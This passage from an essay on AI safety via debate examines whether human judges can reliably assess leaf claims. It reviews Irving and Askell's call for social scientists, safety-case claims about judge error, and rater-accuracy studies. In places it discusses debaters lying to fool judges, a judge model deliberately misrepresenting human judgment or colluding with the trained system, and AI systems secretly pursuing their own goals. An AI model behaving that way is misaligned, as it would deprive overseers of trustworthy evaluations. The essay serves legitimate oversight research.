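Judges' unmeasured error rate on leaf claims could be lower than the rates in these experiments, because a leaf claim is smaller than a detective story or a complete program. It could also be higher, because trained debaters would choose which leaf claim gets judged. To measure it, researchers would have to train debaters in a protocol that narrows the dispute step by step, collect the leaf claims they reach, and have people judge each one. Mathematics would be a practical place to start, because an expert or a proof checker could check whether each disputed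 step is valid.

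## The call for social scientists and what it concedes

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help find out whether people judge well enough for debate to work. They thought that most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run experiments on this question. They announced that OpenAI was starting the work and hiring full-time social scientists. The call came from inside the research programme, since Irving had co-written the first debate paper a year earlier and later co-wrote several of the theorems that take the judge's answers as given.

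### Why theory cannot settle the question

Irving and Askell start with a simple form of training in which developers ask people many questions about what is better or worse and train a system on the answers. If people always answered correctly, only the machine-learning problems would remain, but Irving and Askell give four reasons why people won't. Biases distort quick judgments. People may lack the necessary knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than anyone can do in their head. And some questions have answers that are correct only within a community, such as how much money a player should hand back in a game of trust.

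Irving and Askell still assume that a right answer exists in these cases. It is roughly the answer a person would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are cautious about whether the idea fits real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes. Nobody can observe such an answer, so any experiment needs a stand-in for it.

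Debate could make people's answers more accurate if biased judges drop a bias once a debater points it out, or less accurate if they reward debaters for producing more statements that support it. Like the 2018 paper, Irving and Askell expect debate to work only above some threshold of judging ability, but they call this an intuition. The threshold might differ so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The proofs can't show whether people are above the threshold, because they omit the judge's reasoning by design.

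### People in the debaters' roles

In 2019, AI systems could not hold a debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters as well as the judge, which would make it a pure social science experiment. The goal would be to find out whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Honesty could wrongly appear to win if the debaters were picked at random, because lying well takes practice. Researchers would have to train the debaters, let them compete and keep the winners. Even then, there might be a better lie that nobody had found.

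The task also needs a right answer that the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, and a false answer that sounds plausible. The judge needs some facts to check. The full argument must be too long for one debater to write out, since otherwise the opponent adds nothing. The debaters' manner must not give away who is lying.

Irving and Askell built a small debate prototype using photographs of cats and dogs. Both debaters see the photograph, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and, at the end, one pixel that each debater reveals. Those pixels are the only evidence that can't be false. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions. But the judge could also catch the liar by asking each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because it is harder to invent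 details of a cat than to describe a dog you can see. An AI liar might not have that difficulty, so Irving and Askell didn't trust the result.

They also tried debates between experts with a layperson as judge. One debate was about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problems, are probably equal. Even the layperson who was present throughout sided with the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater didn't know about and never corrected. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions. Every judge identified the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript.

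Irving and Askell offer the second transcript only as an illustration, and two debates can't show that the questions made the difference. The first debate does show a kind of error that is hidden in the theorems. In a proof, a judge who misreads a question is an oracle with a different answer, although in practice she may only need a chance to ask what the question means.

### Looking for superjudges

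Irving and Askell took their hope for better judges from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who, for years, predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Teams of these "superforecasters" did better still, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later. Irving and Askell thought similar research might find, train or assemble "superjudges".

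Most of their research questions follow from this hope. They ask how well untrained people judge, whether training helps, whether teams beat individuals, and which styles of debate are easiest to judge. They also want a way to identify good judges without an answer key, although researchers would need an answer key to check that it works. They ask whether good judges in one field are also good judges in others, and they consider such transfer necessary for trusting debate on questions that have no independent answer.

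Forecasters have the advantage of eventually being scored, because the predicted event either happens or doesn't, but nobody can score debate judges on the questions for which developers most want debate.

The project would also be large. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions for an AI system that outperforms people at most valuable work. With the constants in its proof, Theorem 6.2 would require about 20 million judgments on one disputed leaf.

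### Results that would count against debate

Several outcomes of these experiments would weaken the case for debate. Practised liars might beat practised honest debaters. Debate might strengthen the judge's biases. There might be no way to tell good judges from bad ones, or skill at judging might not carry over from one field to another.

Irving and Askell say they would value a negative result, since it would leave time to switch to another method or to slow dangerous development through policy. They think a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as AI systems improve. If human liars can already fool a judge, AI liars probably can too, but a stronger liar might still fool a judge who withstands human ones. Their main worry is therefore that experiments will wrongly suggest that a method works.

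The debate about P and BPP complicates this argument. The liar won, but a different format might have prevented that. A single failure is therefore evidence only against a particular combination of judge, task and rules, and only failures in many formats would be evidence against debate as a whole.

Partly for this reason, Irving and Askell would settle for learning that one format is reliably better than another, since such a comparison may hold up better for future systems than an absolute score. But researchers would need about 1,250 debates in each format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 70 per cent judge accuracy, at the usual standards of significance. Debates can also be long, and one of the informal expert debates took many hours.

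Experiments with human debaters exposed a serious weakness in debate itself rather than in the judges. Buhl and colleagues credit the experiments with drawing attention to the obfuscated arguments problem, which led theorists to change the rules of debate.

### The call in 2026

Seven years later, other researchers renewed the call. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes itself as a call to arms and states that cognitive science has so far had little influence on how companies build advanced AI systems. One of its questions is what human feedback measures. Psychologists know, for instance, that people's preference between two options can change when an irrelevant third is added, and that people often settle for the first acceptable answer. According to the proposal, researchers have rarely applied such findings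 to how people rate open-ended text.

In a paper written with Irving and others, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased judgment that depends on context
- values that differ and conflict
- limited attention
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- limited expertise for checking answers

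Debate mainly helps with attention, because the judge reads one leaf claim instead of the whole argument. Conflicting values are a different problem. If people disagree about a leaf claim because they want different things, no judge is mistaken, so an error rate has no clear meaning.

Anthropic lists the problem too. Its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* sets out work that researchers could do now to reduce catastrophic risks, and Irving cited it when he proposed letting Bob overrule the judge. An unofficial summary of the agenda lists three difficulties in overseeing systems that exceed human expertise: noisy judgments, systematic errors that people might not recognise, and the cost of specialist evaluation. The proposed remedies include AI assistance for judges, training strong models with weak supervisors, and reading a model's honesty from its internal workings.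 If either of the last two worked, less would depend on the judge's verdict.

The original reason for using human debaters no longer holds, because AI models now debate fluently. Hackenburg and colleagues found that they changed people's opinions more than elite human debaters did. An experiment with human debaters could therefore make judges look better than they are.

### The judge in a safety case

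The evidence that Irving and Askell wanted would support a specific part of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Training takes more judgments than people can supply, so a model imitates human judges and decides most debates. The safety case therefore needs to claim both that the human judgments have bounded systematic error relative to reality (C5.1) and that the model's imitation has bounded systematic error relative to the human judgments (C5.2).

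The errors can add up. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of leaf claims and the imitation differs from their answers on another 1 per cent, the judge that debaters face may be wrong about 2 per cent.

For C5.1, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates but list three objections. Nobody knows how low the error must be. Researchers can compare judgments with true answers in a field like mathematics, but the results may not carry over to fields where answers are harder to verify. In those fields, researchers can check that judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases, but these checks would miss any undiscovered bias.

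C5.2 is easier to test in one respect, because a developer can put the same leaf claim to the model and to people and compare their answers without knowing which answer is right. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They would argue that the model isn't capable of such deception, but they don't know whether this argument will work for sufficiently capable models. An honest judge model can also be easy to mislead. Kenton and colleagues note that convincing a judge model is often easier than solving the task.

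The quality of judgment matters more because the safety case also requires evidence that the debaters haven't avoided any highly rewarded strategy. Meeting this requirement prevents a system from hiding good counterarguments if the judge is reliable, but a thorough search for reward also finds an unreliable judge's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

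They expect random error to average out in training, but it still matters when the trained system produces a research paper. Before anyone uses the paper, the developer holds several debates about it and accepts it only if it passes all of them. Suppose there are 50 debates, and random error makes a sound paper fail each one with a probability of 2 per cent. The paper then passes all 50 only 36 per cent of the time. Rejecting sound papers wastes work but does little damage, whereas a false paper that exploits a consistent bias could pass every debate.

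The safety case allows for some judge error. It assumes any remaining error could do the worst possible harm, and it restricts the system so that a few errors can't cause a disaster. It also excludes value judgments and covers only questions about AI research, where Buhl and colleagues expect less systematic bias. They still predict that good human input will be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

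### Tasks that people judge badly

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Buhl, Irving and two others, gives reasons to doubt that AI research is such a favourable subject. It is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. One such task is to estimate, from a large body of research, how likely the next AI system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

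A debate about that question would break it into smaller ones, and some of these would still be difficult. Suppose an experiment used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A judge might have to decide how relevant the result is to a different, more capable model. Experts could disagree, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that relied on the experiment. The paper points out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each of these smaller questions clearly and correctly. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often this is true in alignment research.

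The paper is less hopeful about superjudges than Irving was in 2019. It concludes that careful selection and training of judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation will probably not be enough. The history of science offers some support for this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, so a panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have agreed on this and been wrong. Experiments eventually corrected the belief, but a developer who wrongly judges a dangerous AI system to be safe may not be able to correct the mistake.

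Correct leaf judgments may not be enough either. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same theory of how the system works, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is 10 per cent. Even if a judge assessed every paper correctly, confidence in the overall conclusion could still be far too high. According to the paper, existing protocols have no good way to combine such evidence.

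### Two readings of the call

On one reading, the call for social scientists concedes that the theorems leave out the hard part, which is whether people judge leaf claims reliably. The theorems move the problem of unreliable judgment from whole answers to leaf claims, but the proofs work for any oracle, so they contain no information about human judges. Human reliability has to be established by other means, and psychology has no ready method for doing so.

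Researchers also can't measure human judgment once and use the result in the theorem, because the error rate that matters is the one on the induced distribution of leaf claims. That distribution changes with the rules and the debaters, even if Irving and Askell are right to reassure readers that "humans will not" change when alignment methods do.

On the other reading, a good theorem isolates a premise so that people can test it. Cryptographers can prove that certain encryption schemes are secure if factoring large numbers is hard. They haven't proved that factoring is hard, but the proof shows people what to attack, and decades of failed attempts are evidence that the schemes are safe. Before debate, it was unclear how to test whether people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, because nobody could check its answers. The theorems replace that question with one about how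 often people misjudge small claims, which researchers can start to answer in fields where experts know the truth.

A theorem also helps locate a failure, which is useful because a Bob who misses flaws needs a different remedy from a judge who dismisses them. Theorists have since also weakened the premise by turning to robust arguments.

The second reading describes the theorems more accurately. Mathematics can't establish how well people reason, and a proof that assumed a particular theory of human psychology would be less useful than one that works for any judge. But the comparison with cryptography also shows how little evidence supports the premise. People trust that factoring is hard because capable attackers have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. Debate has no comparably long public record of attempts to train debaters to mislead human judges about leaf claims with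 known answers.

The premise is also false in its simplest form, since people consistently misjudge some very small claims, such as whether a believable conclusion follows from two premises. Researchers still need to test whether people are accurate enough on some restricted class of leaf claims when opponents are trained to find the ones people get wrong.

### What social scientists can measure

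Where reliable answers exist, researchers can measure error rates on a large scale. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's model Sonnet.

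Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures don't describe human judgment in general. The questions were also whole tasks, not leaf claims. But the study shows why an average can mislead. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, and their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7 per cent). But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent.

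Something similar happened when Google's Gemini divided each task into smaller ones. Raters' overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5 per cent, but their accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Gemini often filled in answers to the subtasks for raters to review, and on one set of questions it did so for 96 per cent of them. Dividing a task did not make people good at spotting the model's errors when no opponent pointed to them. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

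The quality of the answer key limits how small an error rate researchers can measure. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90 per cent accurate. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect judge would appear wrong 10 per cent of the time. Labels this accurate are good enough to tell a poor judge from a fair one, but a developer would need a far more accurate key to confirm an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Such a key could be made for formal mathematics but not for most research questions.

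Social scientists can also find out which training, interfaces and rules make judges more accurate. Irving and Askell point out that social scientists would have more freedom here than in most of their work, because the aim is to improve judgment rather than describe how people ordinarily judge. A developer can train judges, dismiss those who do badly, or stop asking questions that people answer poorly. Maps of known biases would help the developer decide which questions to drop and which leaf claims debaters should be able to block.

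*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests imitating the gap between people and a more capable AI system by using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would judge debates about these tasks, and the experts would supply the answers. Another option is to use finished research whose results appeared after the AI debaters' training data ends, so that the experimenters know the outcome but the debaters don't.

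### Missing answers and stronger debaters

Researchers can detect some errors even on questions without known answers. In an experiment that Irving and Askell describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such decisions to see whether the bias shrinks.

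A test like this can reveal judges' mistakes but can't rule them out. Suppose judges answer yes or no about pairs of leaf claims that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and they give different answers for 10 per cent of the pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5 per cent of all their answers are wrong. But judges who answered every pair consistently could still be wrong about all of them, so a consistency test can't provide the maximum error rate that a safety case needs.

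To get a maximum, a developer would have to extrapolate from questions with known answers. This is why Irving and Askell want to know whether judging ability carries over between fields. If the same people judged well in physics, law and history, they might judge well elsewhere too. But the test could only include fields where someone can establish the answers, and whatever prevents that in other fields may also make them difficult to judge. Wei Dai raised this problem with measuring ε, and more studies in verifiable fields wouldn't remove it.

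Debaters stronger than any in the experiments are a separate problem, which remains even when the answers are known. If researchers test 1,000 arguments for false leaf claims, drawn at random from those a debater can produce, and none fools the judges, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such arguments would succeed. A debater able to search through a million similar arguments might still find up to 3,000 that work. A more capable debater might also think of arguments unlike any in the test, and the 0.3 per cent limit would not apply to those.

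Researchers can narrow this gap by training debaters specifically to beat the judge. *Can we trust the judge*, an online proposal that builds on the safety case, would bring methods from cognitive science into tests of debate protocols. Irving and Askell foresaw that each time the task changed, researchers might have to find or retrain skilled debaters before they could test the judge again. In Buhl and colleagues' scheme, the system also keeps training after deployment, so the debaters would keep changing after the last test of the judges.
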